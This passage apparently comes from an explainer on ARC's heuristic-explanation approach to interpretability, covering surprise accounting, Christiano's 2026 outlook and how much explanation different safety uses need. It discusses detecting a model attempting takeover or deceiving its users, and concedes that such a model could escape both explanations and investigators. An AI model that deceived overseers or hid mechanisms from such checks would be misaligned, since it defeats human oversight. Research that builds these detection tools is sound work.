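An explanation could satisfy this simply by containing the answer, so ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. The algorithm must also derive its estimate from the network's structure. If the network outputs 1 on a hundred inputs and the algorithm has found no reason for this, it may not use those outputs to predict 1 on other inputs. ARC has no formal definition of this requirement.

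ARC has a stricter standard for full understanding, called surprise accounting. It adds up the bits of unexplained coincidence that an explanation relies on and those that remain afterwards. The total should be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to choose the model's weights. The explanation of the 10-parameter network used about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparing coefficients, and 22 for two pairs of coefficients that are almost equal. ARC thinks this plausibly meets the standard. Listing every case in a deep network would not meet it, because there are too many cases.

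Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, returned as its executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says that explanations of neural networks very likely exist, since mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising pattern they found in a computation. He is less optimistic about finding them, and gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the approach fails, he thinks ARC may well know within 6 to 12 months.

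The evidence so far comes from small networks and artificial problems. ARC has matched random testing on problems such as estimating the size of a region bounded by randomly chosen planes. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* reports estimates of the accuracy of Gross and colleagues' largest-number network. These estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees are, because the estimates approximate errors, while the proofs assume the worst case.

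A commenter on Christiano's post claims to have explained the 432-parameter network completely, but the code is private. The accuracy they report also matches the result of random testing to six decimal places. An independent random test would normally differ slightly from the exact value, so the commenter may have calculated the accuracy from the same random sample.

In the discussion, Christiano describes what such an explanation would provide. An explanation of a chess program should predict how often the program wins from a given position more efficiently than playing out the games, but nobody would learn chess from it. It would never contain the statement that a model is "trying" to take over, but a developer could use it to estimate how likely an investigation of an incident would be to find something horribly wrong. That estimate should rise sharply if the model were attempting a takeover.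 Christiano concedes that this approach could miss a takeover that investigators would also fail to notice.

Another commenter objects that whether a model serves people's intentions also depends on those people and their situation, so analyzing the weights cannot determine which questions to ask. ARC's conjecture leaves a related gap because it covers only average accuracy over random questions, whereas a safety team would choose questions based on its suspicions.

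### How much explanation each use needs

Finding a lead for an investigation requires the least explanation. A feature label or a small part of an attribution graph is enough if it suggests a hypothesis that someone can test in another way, and a wrong label wastes only the time spent on the test.

Researchers can correct a behaviour without knowing the algorithm behind it if they have a reliable way to change it. The intervention should work on new prompts, do better than simpler alternatives such as rewording the prompt, and leave other behaviour intact. Checking other behaviour matters because a side effect could look like success, as the steering of Sonnet 4.5 shows.

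To predict a failure, an explanation has to describe a variable and an operation precisely enough for someone to construct an input that breaks it. It can still omit much of the circuit. Gao and colleagues' incomplete description of the bracket circuit was enough to predict that a long list would mislead the model. Estimating how often a rare failure will happen is harder, because the explanation has to account for every part that affects the probability. A person doesn't have to read this explanation if the estimate is reliable, but estimates are most useful for failures too rare to observe, and those estimates are the hardest to check.

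Ruling out a mechanism requires the most complete explanation. ARC gives the example of a circuit that detects curves in images. To prove that the circuit works as described, researchers would have to show that no other neurons cancel its output, but they usually assume there are none unless someone has found them. Researchers who assumed this about GPT-2 Small would have missed the negative name movers and the backup heads.

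Interchange interventions can show that, on the tested inputs, an answer doesn't depend on a particular variable at a particular location. But to conclude that a model never deceives its users, researchers would have to account for every way it could. Finding no sign of deception in a set of attribution graphs is weak evidence for this, because many graphs give little insight, and error nodes can hide a mechanism even in a graph that otherwise makes sense.
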